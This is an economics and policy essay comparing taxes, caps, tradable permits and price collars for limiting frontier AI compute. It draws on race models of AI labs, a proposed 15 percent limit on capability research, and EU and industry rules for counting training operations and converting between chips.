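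The formula rests on strong assumptions. It treats the cost and benefit curves as straight lines near the target. It assumes that every unit does the same harm whoever uses it, that nobody cheats, that the regulator can't adjust the rule later, and that errors about cost are unrelated to errors about benefit. It also assumes that the cap divides the cuts among companies as cheaply as possible, as trading would. Separate limits for each company would lose that saving too.

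In *Prices vs. Quantities*, an article that borrows Weitzman's title, Kang (2026) describes Weitzman's approach as best suited to a regulator with plenty of information but few tools. Kang notes that Kaplow and Shavell objected in 2002 that regulators don't have to choose a single tax rate. A tax whose rate rises with the harm could do better than a flat tax or a cap.

### Which case frontier AI resembles

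People who favour a firm cap on AI often have in mind a threshold above which harm rises sharply. If everyone knew that a model trained with more than 100 units of compute would be catastrophic, the hundred-and-first unit would do far more harm than the hundredth. Weitzman's b would then be very large, and a tax that let compute rise slightly above the target could be disastrous.

But nobody knows where the cliff is. Suppose it could be anywhere between 80 and 120 units, with every point equally likely. Each extra unit in that range then adds 2.5 percentage points to the chance of disaster. The expected harm from each extra unit is constant, so b is zero and, by the formula, a tax is better. A severe enough disaster would require an enormous tax, but severity alone doesn't make a cap better than a tax.

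Many economists have preferred a carbon tax to a cap, mainly because each ton of carbon dioxide emitted in a given year does about the same harm. The gas stays in the air for a very long time, so one year's emissions barely change the total. Compute looks similar if danger builds up gradually, as developers learn from thousands of experiments over many years, but quite different if a single run can produce the dangerous model.

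A better argument for a cap is that a regulator's errors about the costs and benefits of limiting AI compute are probably positively correlated. Suppose a developer discovers a much better training method. Each unit of compute becomes more valuable, so giving it up costs the developer more, but each unit may also become more dangerous, so giving it up does more good. Under a tax, developers would use more compute just when the regulator would want them to use less.

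Robert Stavins showed in 1996 how much this can matter. The covariance between the two errors, divided by c, must be subtracted from the tax's advantage. In the earlier example with b = 1, suppose that whenever the cost is 2 higher than expected, the benefit is 0.5 higher too. Cutting the unit that companies leave uncut would then have brought a benefit of 11 instead of 10.5. That is exactly what companies save by not cutting it, so the tax's advantage of 0.5 disappears. The argument holds even without a known cliff, as long as what makes compute more useful also tends to make it more dangerous.

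It's also unclear how developers would respond to a higher price. If they thought the first company to build superintelligence would win everything, they might pay almost any tax to keep going, so c would be very large. The regulator would then need a very high tax to reduce compute, but a small error in the tax wouldn't change total compute much. With c = 10, an error of 2 in the tax changes compute by only 0.2 units. If many of a developer's projects were barely worth doing, the same error could change compute a lot.

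### A floor and a ceiling on the price

A regulator can also combine a tax and a cap. *Effluent Charges and Licenses Under Uncertainty*, a 1976 paper by Marc Roberts and Michael Spence, proposed that the regulator issue a fixed number of permits, pay companies for the ones they don't use, and charge a fee for any pollution beyond their permits. No company would sell a permit for less than the regulator pays or buy one for more than the fee, so the payment sets a floor on the permit price and the fee sets a ceiling. This combination is now called a price collar.

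Suppose the regulator in the two-developer example issues 12 permits, with a price floor of 4 and a price ceiling of 8. If its cost estimates are right, the permit price is 6 and the collar has no effect. The table shows what happens if the true costs are twice or half its estimates.

| True cost of cutting | Cap of 12 | Tax of 6 | Cap of 12 with a collar of 4 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the estimate | 12 units used, price 12 | 16 units used | 14.7 units used, price 8 |
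| As estimated | 12 units used, price 6 | 12 units used | 12 units used, price 6 |
| Half the estimate | 12 units used, price 3 | 6 units used | 9.3 units used, price 4 |

Under a collar, compute varies less than under a tax, and the price varies less than under a cap. A pure tax is a collar whose floor and ceiling are the same, and a pure cap is a collar with a floor of zero and no ceiling. So a regulator that chooses the best collar does at least as well, on average, as it would with either. Roberts and Spence also showed that several steps, each with its own number of permits and price, could follow the harm more closely.

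For AI, the price floor seems easier to defend than the price ceiling. If the regulator has issued too many permits, the floor takes some off the market. The ceiling adds permits when demand for compute is highest, which might be because someone has just made a dangerous breakthrough. The regulator could limit how many it adds. With only one extra permit in reserve, the total in the example could not exceed 13, but the price would rise above the ceiling to 10.5.

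### When nobody knows whose compute is dangerous

Kang studies a regulator that knows much less. Users differ in how much they want a good and in how much harm they do per unit. The regulator knows how demand varies among users and the average harm per unit, but not which users do the most harm. It can set any schedule of prices, including one that makes large amounts prohibitively expensive, and it chooses the schedule with the best worst-case result.

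If demand has no known link to harm, or if heavy users are known to do more harm per unit, the best policy for a harmful activity is a ceiling on each user, with no tax. Users below the ceiling are unaffected. If heavy users are known to do less harm per unit, the best policy is a flat tax equal to the average harm.

The two developers show why. Suppose their harm per unit averages 8, but the regulator doesn't know how it splits between them. It could be 16 for one and 0 for the other. With equal limits of 6, the total harm is 96 however it splits. If they trade so that A uses 4 and B uses 8, the total could be as low as 64 or as high as 128, so a regulator that plans for the worst case won't allow the trade. A ceiling of 6 is right here because lowering it by one more unit would cost A 4 and B 12, and the average cost of 8 equals the average harm per unit.

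The choice between a ceiling and a tax then depends on whether the companies that use the most compute are more or less dangerous per unit of compute. They may be more dangerous, because they train the most capable models, and this would favor a ceiling. Or they may be less dangerous, because they can afford more safety staff and testing, and this would favor a tax.

In a supplement, Kang returns to Weitzman's problem, in which the regulator is uncertain about a whole industry's costs and benefits. Each unit of reduction is equally valuable on average, so b is zero and a tax would be better under Weitzman's formula. Kang's regulator instead chooses a fixed total, because it fears that a reduction will be most valuable when it is most expensive. Kang notes that a government could implement the fixed total with tradable permits, although the model contains no trading.

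Kang's work supports a ceiling on each user in one model and a cap on total use in the other, but it does not prove that permits are best for AI. The articles' examples include vaccines, guns and pollution, not AI. The first model has a very large number of small users, whereas frontier AI has a few big ones. Both models require the regulator to know the average harm, which nobody knows for frontier AI. Kang also stresses that the result for a fixed total applies when information is scarce and the regulator wants to guard against the worst case. A regulator that cared about average results could reasonably choose differently.

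The best policy also depends on what is known about the range of possible harms. For a beneficial activity whose value per unit lies within known bounds, Kang finds that the best policy is a subsidy with two rates. The equivalent for a harmful activity would be a low tax on the first units and a high tax beyond some amount, which is close to the progressive compute tax that felipecalerof proposed.

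### When developers disagree about the risk

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) study AI directly and find a different problem with taxes. In their model, a single developer can release an AI system to everyone or first test it on a limited number of users. The developer is more optimistic about the risks than the rest of society, and the regulator can't observe how optimistic it is.

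Suppose society thinks a system has a 10 percent chance of doing $100 billion of harm, and the developer thinks the chance is 1 percent. If the government promises to tax the developer by the full amount of any harm, the expected tax is $10 billion by society's estimate but only $1 billion by the developer's. The government could multiply the tax by ten to make up the difference, but the right multiplier depends on what the developer believes. If the developer instead thinks the chance is 5 percent, it would expect to pay $50 billion under the same multiplier, and might abandon a system that society would want.

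Charging $10 billion in advance would remove that problem. But the developer also has to choose between testing and immediate release, and that choice depends on what it expects the tests to show. In the model, the developer is more optimistic than society about how much the results will reassure society. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that taxes based on expected harm also fail. They contrast this with work by Joshua Gans (2025), in which taxes set in advance reach the best outcome, and attribute the difference to the private beliefs in their model.

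In an earlier version with the same title, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles worked out taxes that would achieve the best outcome but warned that they would be hard to apply. The difficulties they mention include disagreement and limited liability. A company worth $200 billion can't pay for $1 trillion of harm, so making it liable for the full amount won't make it careful enough. A tax on compute avoids this problem because the company pays before any harm occurs.

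Their preferred policy in 2026 has two stages. The regulator first either allows the release or requires a test on a limited number of users. After seeing the test results, it either allows a wider release or has the system withdrawn. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes. The policy is a direct limit on users rather than compute, and with only one developer there is nobody to trade with.

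The disagreement they describe would also be a problem for permits. A developer that thinks the risks are small expects fewer accidents, lawsuits and delays, so it will pay more for a permit. If B values compute more than A only because B is more optimistic, trading moves compute from the cautious company to the reckless one without changing the total. Equal limits would not have this effect, but a tax would, because B would keep more of its compute at any given price.

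### Proposals to tax AI

Proposals for AI taxes mostly aim at other problems. Faivre and Cen give three purposes for them: discouraging harmful activity, sharing out AI's costs and gains, and funding regulators. Only the first depends on the tax changing what companies do. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, for example, would impose a one-time tax on large AI companies, paid in shares, to start a public wealth fund. Faivre and Cen also report that Virginia's lawmakers have approved what seems to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. A tax on one input to compute is therefore further along than any permit scheme.

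The tax base, meaning what is taxed, determines which kinds of AI work a tax reaches. One option is tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Companies already bill for tokens, but as Faivre and Cen point out, taxing them mostly misses the training of new models. It could also encourage companies to move work in-house, where token use isn't billed.

A tax on buying data-centre compute would apply to both training and inference. Large developers could avoid it by building their own data centres, unless it also covered companies' use of their own compute. That use has no sale price to take a percentage of, so the tax would have to be a fixed amount per unit, as in the two-developer example.

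Electricity is the easiest of the three to measure, since utilities already meter it, and a tax on it covers everything in the building. But as with the power-based permits for inference, a meter doesn't show what the power was for, and a company with more efficient chips pays less for the same compute. The tax would also fall first on the data-centre operator and reach AI developers only through higher prices.

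Faivre and Cen suggest a way to avoid arguments over what counts as AI. If a company advertises an AI product, the government could tax all its data-centre activity. Outsiders can read advertisements, so they could check at least this part of the rule. The company might respond by advertising less, which Faivre and Cen think would usefully curb exaggerated claims.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should give priority to a token tax. They worry about lost tax revenue, stagnant wages and inequality between countries, not the speed of frontier development. If a customer's tokens cost $1 and the tax is 10 percent, the AI company pays 10 cents to the government of the customer's country, so countries without big AI companies would get some of the money. The tax would apply only to sales to final consumers, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be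 exempt. Training and internal research would also be exempt, which makes the tax nearly useless for controlling the pace of frontier development.

They also compare a token tax with a tax on FLOP. They accept that FLOP may be easier to audit, but prefer tokens as a measure of the human work that AI replaces. If a developer improves its model so that 1,000 tokens take half as much computation, a FLOP tax on those tokens would fall by half, although they replace just as much work. They argue that a token tax would stay the same.

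That only follows if the tax is a fixed amount per token. Their example is a percentage of the price, so if the developer passed its savings on and the price fell from $1 to 50 cents, the tax would fall from 10 cents to 5. The flaw they see in the FLOP tax may not matter to a regulator that wants to limit computation, but it would matter to one that wants to limit capability, because a FLOP tax, like a fixed cap, limits capability less as methods improve.

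### Whether tax agencies could enforce a compute tax

Faivre and Cen's main practical argument is that governments already know how to collect taxes. Tax agencies have auditors, legal powers and records of many AI companies, and companies have accountants who know how to comply. A new permit regulator would have to build all of this. In the United States, the Senate can also pass tax laws by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, whereas most other bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster.

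This argument works well for profits, sales and electricity. When one company sells compute to another, an auditor can compare the buyer's records with the seller's. But when a developer trains a model on its own chips, there is no sale to record. To tax that run, the agency would need to know how many operations the chips performed, which income tax records don't show. Faivre and Cen acknowledge that separating AI from other data-centre activity would require new metering and reporting standards.

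The token tax has a similar difficulty. Irwin and colleagues rate it as highly auditable, and they want cloud providers to check the number of tokens from outside the model. But they describe both this method and their fallback, a standard charge based on average use, as unsolved problems. For now, auditors would need inside access to the model, and companies that run models on their own hardware could escape the system entirely. Tax agencies have the power to demand such access, but they would still need new ways to count tokens.

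Even if a government could collect a tax perfectly, it would still have to choose the rate. A tax meant to correct a harm should roughly equal the harm done by one more unit of the taxed activity. Faivre and Cen describe the probability and expected harm of an AI catastrophe as inherently speculative. They suggest addressing the risks of very large models by taxing unusually high profits instead. That tax could fund oversight, but it wouldn't make a dangerous run cost more than a safe one that earned the same profit. They also warn that companies may come to see a tax as a fee that entitles them to carry on.

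### What a citizen could state and check

A citizen could state a tax as a price: "Developers pay $6 for each unit of compute." If the rate were flat, with no exemptions, anyone could divide the revenue by the rate to find how much compute companies had declared. Revenue of $72, for example, would mean 12 units. If safe companies received credits or large ones paid higher rates, the revenue figure alone would not be enough to work out the total. Under either design, a citizen could not know the total in advance or tell from the tax rate whether that total would be low enough to be safe.

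A cap tells citizens from the start how much compute the scheme allows. A public register could show that the regulator had issued exactly 12 permits, though only auditors could confirm that companies had used no more compute than their permits allowed. Trading also produces a public permit price, and a price near zero is a sign that the cap is barely constraining companies. A price collar makes the total harder to work out, because citizens would also have to know how many permits the regulator might add and at what price.

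Violations of a ceiling on each run are probably the easiest to detect. Kang mentions work by Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer, who attribute the popularity of quantity limits partly to how easy it is to detect violations. An engineer who sees a run of 9 units under a ceiling of 7 knows that the company has broken the rule. To know that developers had exceeded a total of 12, the engineer would need figures for every run at every company. But the ceiling gives no public price, so outsiders can't see what it costs. Under the equal limits of 6, the last unit cost company A 4 and company B 12, and nobody outside the two companies would have known.

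## What models of the AI race say about limits on speed

AI developers might all prefer a slower race and still keep racing, because each would lose by slowing down alone. As 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* explains, every week a company holds back, a rival can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. In 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework to let it relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar ones. Companies sometimes slow down anyway. In 2026 OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests.

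No developer falls behind by obeying a rule that binds every developer. How much the rule helps depends on how valuable it is to arrive first and how much safer a slower pace would be.

### Three labs and one prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models three identical labs during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its compute among customers, safety research and capability research. It picks one share for capability research and keeps it for the whole period. Safety research always gets 5 percent, and customers get the rest. At full speed, capability research gets 50 percent and customers get 45 percent.

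If F is capability, x the research share and K the lab's total compute, then

speed of progress = φ(F) × √(xK).

K doubles every six months whatever the lab does. φ(F) rises tenfold over the period because better models help more with research. Because of the square root, a lab needs four times the research compute to go twice as fast.

The danger each month is

(h + k × speed) × e^(−S).

Here h is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, k is the danger of each step up in capability, and S is the lab's safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the normal share cuts all later danger by about 64 percent. A lab that slows down reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also spends longer at each one. If safety research achieved nothing, slowing down would only add to the risk, and in this model even a common rule wouldn't slow labs down.

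A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. If no catastrophe occurs, one lab wins a commercial prize, which Gan sets at half the industry's total value. A lab that arrives a year before a rival is 2.5 times as likely as that rival to win.

Gan adds up the monthly danger into a total, H, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). A 75 percent probability means that H is about 1.39. A lab that delays alone loses some of its chance at the prize and reduces only the danger from its own models, which is a third of the total. It therefore accepts another month of delay only if the same delay at all three labs would lower H by at least

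Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much an early arrival improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With N = 3, r = 0.0025, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, this comes to about 0.083. If all three labs delay together, their odds stay the same and the danger from all three falls, so a month's delay is worthwhile whenever H falls by at least r, or 0.0025, about 1/33 of the earlier threshold.

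### What a common rule changes

The racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that is best for the labs as a group, they finish in 69 months and the chance falls to about 6 percent. If the rule also made every lab put 25 percent of its compute into safety, the chance would be 4.1 percent. But slowing the labs to 69 months requires cutting capability research from 50 percent of compute to 0.06 percent, which is close to a ban.

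The 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs to the model, so they aren't evidence that labs are racing this fast or that the danger is this high. The AI Futures Project offered them "for the sake of example", along with the number of companies and a guess that good regulation could cut the risk to around 40 percent. Gan assumed the 50 percent research share and then chose the value of κ that would make racing labs want that share.

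Gan also ran the model with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed.

| | 75 percent at full speed | 25 percent at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe under the common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Research share under the common rule | 0.06% | 0.72% |
| Takeoff period under the common rule | 69 months | about 48 months |
| Fall in H that a racing lab requires for a month's delay | 0.083 | 0.017 |

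The 48-month figure comes from putting the 0.72 percent share into Gan's formula for arrival dates. The common rule still helps, but it removes 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69. If the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, no value of κ makes the labs choose a 50 percent research share. Surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, although Gan argues that the risk should be higher if a full-speed takeoff happens.

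The prize matters more in the dangerous case. If winning no longer depended on speed, but each lab still chose its own pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 12 percent. Removing the prize motive closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule in the dangerous case, and 69 percent in the 25 percent case. These shares are smaller if each lab first has to account for all the danger it creates. The common rule also serves only the labs' interests, so it leaves out the services customers lose and the harm a catastrophe does to everyone else.

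If only one lab cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, its two rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. That is 27 percent of the reduction that would result if the same limit bound all three labs. A more realistic cut to 10 percent lowers the chance to 68 percent if one lab makes it and 52 percent if all three do. If the prize were a smaller part of the industry's value, a small cut by one lab would make its rivals speed up instead.

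Requiring more safety work without limiting speed reduces risk less than one might expect. When every lab has to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety, the racing labs raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent by taking compute from customers, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent. For the same reason, Gan doesn't expect the White House Accord to slow the race.

A US law wouldn't bind everyone either. The AI Futures Project guesses that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. ChinaTalk puts Chinese models about seven months behind, but cites an estimate that the American advantage in compute alone should give a lead of about 13 months. Chinese developers close much of that gap by learning from American models, so their own progress would also suffer if those models improved more slowly. If a domestic rule can delay progress by at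 most a year, the best such rule in Gan's model cuts research to 7.7 percent of compute and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 47 percent. Most of the improvement from 75 to 6 percent therefore requires far more time than a domestic rule might provide.

### Limits on shares and limits on amounts

In Gan's model, halving the share of a lab's compute used for research from 50 to 25 percent delays the end of the takeoff period only from 18 to 22.1 months. Compute doubles every six months, so after six months a quarter of the lab's compute equals half of what it had at the start. Research also has diminishing returns, so half the compute still gives about 71 percent of the speed.

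Gan (2026) calculates in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that halving research would cause a delay of 4.1 months if compute grows and research has diminishing returns. The delay would be 7.5 months if compute didn't grow, and 5.4 months if compute grew but research had no diminishing returns. Without either effect, halving research would double the period from 18 months to 36.

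By contrast, a limit on the amount of research compute doesn't rise as the company buys more chips. The table applies Gan's equations to a lab that starts with 100 units of compute. Gan reports the first two results, and the others follow from the same equations.

| Limit on capability research | Research compute at the start | Research compute at the finish | Months to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
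| None, with a 50 percent share | 50 | 400 | 18 |
| At most 25 percent of compute | 25 | about 320 | 22.1 |
| At most 15 percent of compute | 15 | about 280 | 25.4 |
| At most 50 units | 50 | 50 | 31.7 |
| At most 25 units | 25 | 25 | 44.8 |

The limit of 50 units requires no cut on the first day, but it causes more than three times as much delay as halving the research share. A regulator that wanted a milder limit could let it rise by a set percentage each year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) also suggests that compute growth matters a great deal. In its model, if compute grows half as fast, the length of the tasks that AI can complete also grows half as fast.

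A share limit also gives companies a reason to build more data centres. Under a 15 percent limit, a company that wants one more unit of research compute has to own 6.7 more units and use the other 5.7 for something else. Forethought's essay *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes a similar danger in Plan A, which holds back software progress while companies build huge amounts of compute. If the deal breaks down, that compute could make progress much faster than before. In Gan's model, a lab that went from a 15 percent limit back to 50 percent would immediately have 3.3 times the research compute and make progress about 1.8 times as fast.

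The timing of the delay matters too. The AI Futures Project warns that limiting research to a constant share gains most of its time while AI is still relatively weak, although time is more valuable later. Gan's equations also put most of the delay early. When a lab halves its research share, about 3.7 of the 4.1 months of delay come in the first half of the rise in capability. The second half lasts 3.3 months instead of 2.9. At full speed, three quarters of the danger falls in that second half. felipecalerof therefore prefers restrictions that change over time, so that more of the delay comes when it is most useful.

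### The proposed 15 percent cap

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (November 2026), Larsen and Dean of the AI Futures Project proposed a share limit for actual companies. Each company could use at most 15 percent of its compute for capability research and the rest to serve customers or do safety research. Auditors would check its published figures. Work that improves both safety and capabilities would count toward the limit, so a company couldn't escape it by labeling ordinary research as safety work.

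In their example, a company without the limit uses 64 percent of its compute for capability research and another 2 percent to serve customers in ways that also feed back into training. Cutting this to 15 percent would be a large change, but if compute kept doubling every six months, the company would be back to its original amount of research compute in about 13 months.

Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion" by a year. The term refers to a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. They call the estimate rough and aren't very confident in any detail of the proposal. The AI Futures Project used its own forecasting model for its August proposals, with the median assumptions of two of its researchers. It added another 5 percent to the 5 percent of compute left for capability research, to allow for safety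 work that also improves capabilities.

Gan's equations give a shorter delay for the 15 percent cap, of about 7 months if the lab starts from a 50 percent share, or about 9 months if it starts from 66 percent and would otherwise take 18 months. The comparison is loose because Gan's takeoff period begins only once AI can automate machine-learning engineering. Larsen and Dean think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use it to set up a longer-lasting policy such as Plan A.

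### Who gives up the compute

Extra safety research needs compute that a lab would otherwise use for customers or capability research. In the companion paper, Gan compares these two sources of compute for a single regulated lab. The regulator tries to lower the chance of catastrophe without making customers lose too much or delaying any level of capability by more than a year.

If the compute comes from customers, capability reaches each new level on the same date as before. If it comes from capability research, safety researchers get more time before each new level, but customers wait longer for the finished model and for the compute that finishing it frees up. The better source therefore depends on how much of that compute customers could use. In Gan's main case, the regulator should take compute only from customers if they could use more than 63.5 percent of the lab's total after the takeoff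 period. Below that share, it should also take some from capability research.

Suppose customers may lose services worth 11.5 percent of what they would have received during the takeoff period. Taking compute only from customers, and doing more of the safety work early, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. Also allowing cuts to capability research lowers it by less than one more percentage point. But if research starts with more than about 64 percent of compute, it is better to take the compute from research. This applies to a lab like the one Gan cites, where at least 73 percent of compute spending in its 2026 accounts was for things other than serving paying customers.

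A permit scheme that covered all compute would let companies choose which uses to cut. In Gan's racing model, labs gain nothing from serving customers, so a lab that lost some of its compute would first cut the share it uses to serve them. The cap could take away 45 percent of the lab's compute without reducing its capability research. Real companies need revenue and wouldn't cut service that much, but permits that cover only capability research would avoid the problem.

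In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager modelled developers that buy compute and divide it between safety and performance. When the developers are alike, a higher compute price makes them safer only if performance rises faster with spending than safety does. They also found that subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more cautious than its rivals often reduces overall safety. Permits would raise the price of compute, so by the same reasoning they could reduce safety work unless the regulator exempted that work.

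### What trading might add

None of these models contains a permit market. Gan's two models have no prices. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager's model has a price for compute but no fixed total that developers can trade within. Any claim about how trading would affect such a race is therefore an inference from how the models work.

Companies couldn't trade percentage points under a share limit, because that could change the total compute allowed for research. Suppose one company has 100 units of compute and another has 20, and each may use 15 percent of its compute for research, which makes 18 units in total. If the small company sold five percentage points to the large one, it would give up 1 unit and the large company would gain 5, so the total would rise to 22. To keep the total fixed, permits have to be for amounts of compute.

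A cap on total compute would make one lab's restraint more effective. In Gan's race, a cautious lab can slow itself down but can't stop its rivals from using more compute. Under a cap, it could leave its permits unused, and nobody else could use them. It could also buy permits from its rivals and leave them unused. If it sold its permits instead, its restraint would only move research to another lab.

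Trading would also let the leader go faster without breaking the cap. Suppose three labs each hold permits for 50 units of research compute, so each would finish in 31.7 months. If one lab buys 25 units from each of the others, it would have 100 units and finish in 22.4 months, while the others would take 44.8 months. The total is still 150 units, but the most capable model arrives about nine months earlier. The buyer would reach each level with less safety knowledge and the sellers with more, so total danger could rise or fall. Someone who mainly wants to delay the first very capable model would need a limit on each lab as well as on the total.

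The sellers might not agree to this. In Gan's contest, that trade would raise the buyer's chance of winning the prize from 33 to about 73 percent and cut each seller's to about 14 percent. Together the sellers would lose exactly as much as the buyer gains, so the prize alone gives identical labs no reason to trade. They would need to differ in some way, such as one lab having much better research methods or another needing money more than it wants to win. Otherwise each might keep its permits, and the market would work like an equal limit on every lab.

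## Rules for counting compute

Permits for fixed amounts of compute work only if everyone measures the amounts the same way. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, reports that even training compute has no agreed standard. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of general data. They leave out the compute used for test runs and later improvements.

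When EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now rely much more on other methods, such as training models to reason step by step or training one model on another's outputs (distillation).

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, and the European Commission have both published rules for counting compute against thresholds. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that a threshold should serve only to identify models that deserve a closer look. A rough count is enough for that purpose, because most models are far from the threshold. But under a permit scheme every unit of compute costs money, so any compute the rules exclude saves a developer money.

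### Operations or chip-hours

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let developers count operations in either of two ways. They can work from the hardware,

operations = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation,

where utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach. Or they can work from the model, for which a common approximation is

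operations = 6 × parameters × tokens.

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and the tokens are those in its training data. Of the six operations counted for each parameter and token, about two are used to process the token and four to correct the model afterwards.

One of the Commission's examples is a language model that took 370,000 chip-hours to train on H100s. The Commission used a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second per chip and assumed 50 percent utilisation, which gives about 6.5 × 10^23 operations. If utilisation was really 35 percent, the total would be about 4.6 × 10^23. The developer had published the chip-hours, but an outsider had to estimate the operations.

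The two methods can also disagree when nobody is cheating. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. A developer that recalculated all of them would do about eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* excludes the repeated work because it doesn't make the model more capable, and the Commission excludes it too. An inspector who measured the total from the chips would therefore find about a third more operations than that developer had to report.

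Both bodies count every operation equally, regardless of numerical precision. Many AI chips do about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. On these chips, an hour of 8-bit work would need about twice as many permits as an hour of 16-bit work if permits were measured in operations, but the same number if they were measured in chip-hours. Permits measured in chip-hours would push companies toward lower precision and let them do more operations under the same cap.

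The allowed errors are also too large for a market. The European Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30 percent, so a company that reports 100 units might have used 130. The Frontier Model Forum would accept approximations that change the total by less than 5 percent. For a company that needs 1,000 permits at $10 million each, even 5 percent is worth $500 million.

### Converting one chip into another

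Larsen and Dean count GPU-hours and convert them to a common unit such as H100-equivalents. The simplest conversion compares the chips' peak speeds. In the Commission's examples, an A100 (an older Nvidia chip) does 300 trillion operations a second, so it counts as about 0.3 of an H100. A company that used 200,000 A100-hours would need permits for about 61,000 H100-hours.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, point out that memory speed and the links between chips, as well as arithmetic speed, limit what a large cluster can do. A chip with 30 percent of an H100's arithmetic speed but 50 percent of its memory speed would need only 0.3 of a permit, yet it could do half as much work as an H100 on tasks limited by memory speed. A company that used it for such tasks would get two-thirds more work out of each permit than it would with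 H100s. The regulator could set separate ratios for different kinds of work, but then it would have to know what each chip was doing.

Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, so a small change in a ratio could be worth a lot to them. Larsen and Dean want each company to publish the ratios it uses. That is enough for a disclosure scheme, but in a permit market the regulator would have to publish one table of ratios for all companies. Otherwise two companies with the same number of permits could be allowed different amounts of compute.

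### What belongs to a project

The larger disagreements are about which work to count.

| | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Larsen and Dean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Thresholds | Thresholds | Disclosing and limiting research compute |
| Failed runs and experiments | Leaves out discarded versions | Leaves them out if only people learned from them | Count them as capability research |
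| Private synthetic data | No rule | Counts making it, including what the developer discards | Count making it |
| Training the teacher in distillation | No rule | Leaves it out | Count it when it happens |
| Safety tests | No rule | Leaves them out | Leave them out of capability research unless they also improve capability |
| Idle chips | Nothing to count | Nothing to count | Report them separately |

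The Forum excludes discarded versions because the final model doesn't directly contain what developers learned from them. The European Commission excludes compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans". That wording is awkward now that AI agents do some of the research. If an agent runs a thousand failed experiments and then rewrites the training code, perhaps no human has learned anything, and someone applying the rule literally would count the compute from all thousand experiments.

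A permit scheme meant to slow research has to count the compute used for experiments, because experiments are a large part of what it is supposed to limit. In Larsen and Dean's example, 64 percent of compute goes to capability research, and a rule that counted only final training runs would miss much of it.

Synthetic data is training material that a model has generated. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer keeps the best ten, the Commission counts the compute for all 100. But it doesn't count compute used to make data that is publicly accessible, since it may be impossible to tell such data from other public text. A developer could lower its count by publishing its synthetic data before training on it. Rivals could then use the data too, which would deter some developers, but others might accept that to get a lower count.

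Compute used to serve customers can also become part of training. A company might use a model to answer a customer's question in March and train a new model on the answer in June. If inference were exempt, the company would then have to obtain permits retroactively for the compute it used in March.

Exempting safety work avoids charging companies for tests that everyone wants them to do, but it also gives them a reason to label other work as safety research. Larsen and Dean admit that they can't define the boundary precisely. They would have each company publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that it had classed as non-capability work, chosen at random in proportion to compute. If a tenth of the exempt compute went to capability research, the chance that the sample would include at least one such project would be about 96 percent, but it would fall to 26 percent if the share were one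 percent. Readers would still have to rely on auditors to confirm that the descriptions were honest.

Idle chips are a smaller problem, at 7 percent of compute in Larsen and Dean's example. They include spares, machines under repair and new racks that aren't running yet. They don't matter if permits are measured in operations, because idle chips perform none. If permits are measured in chip-hours, counting idle chips charges companies for keeping spares, while exempting them gives companies a reason to report busy chips as idle.

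### A small model taught by a large one

Distillation shows how much the permit bill depends on the counting rule. Suppose one permit covers 10^23 operations and costs $1 million (all numbers in this example are invented).

Suppose a company trains a small model with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 3 × 10^24 operations. A large teacher model with 500 billion parameters generates 4 trillion tokens, and the company keeps the best 2 trillion for the small model's training data. At two operations per parameter per token, generating the 4 trillion tokens takes 4 × 10^24 operations. Failed runs and experiments take another 2 × 10^24 operations. Training the teacher took 6 × 10^25 operations.

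| Each row adds to the one above | Operations added | Total permits | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run of the small model | 3 × 10^24 | 30 | $30 million |
| The teacher's writing that the company kept | 2 × 10^24 | 50 | $50 million |
| The teacher's writing that it discarded | 2 × 10^24 | 70 | $70 million |
| Failed runs and experiments | 2 × 10^24 | 90 | $90 million |
| Training the teacher | 6 × 10^25 | 690 | $690 million |

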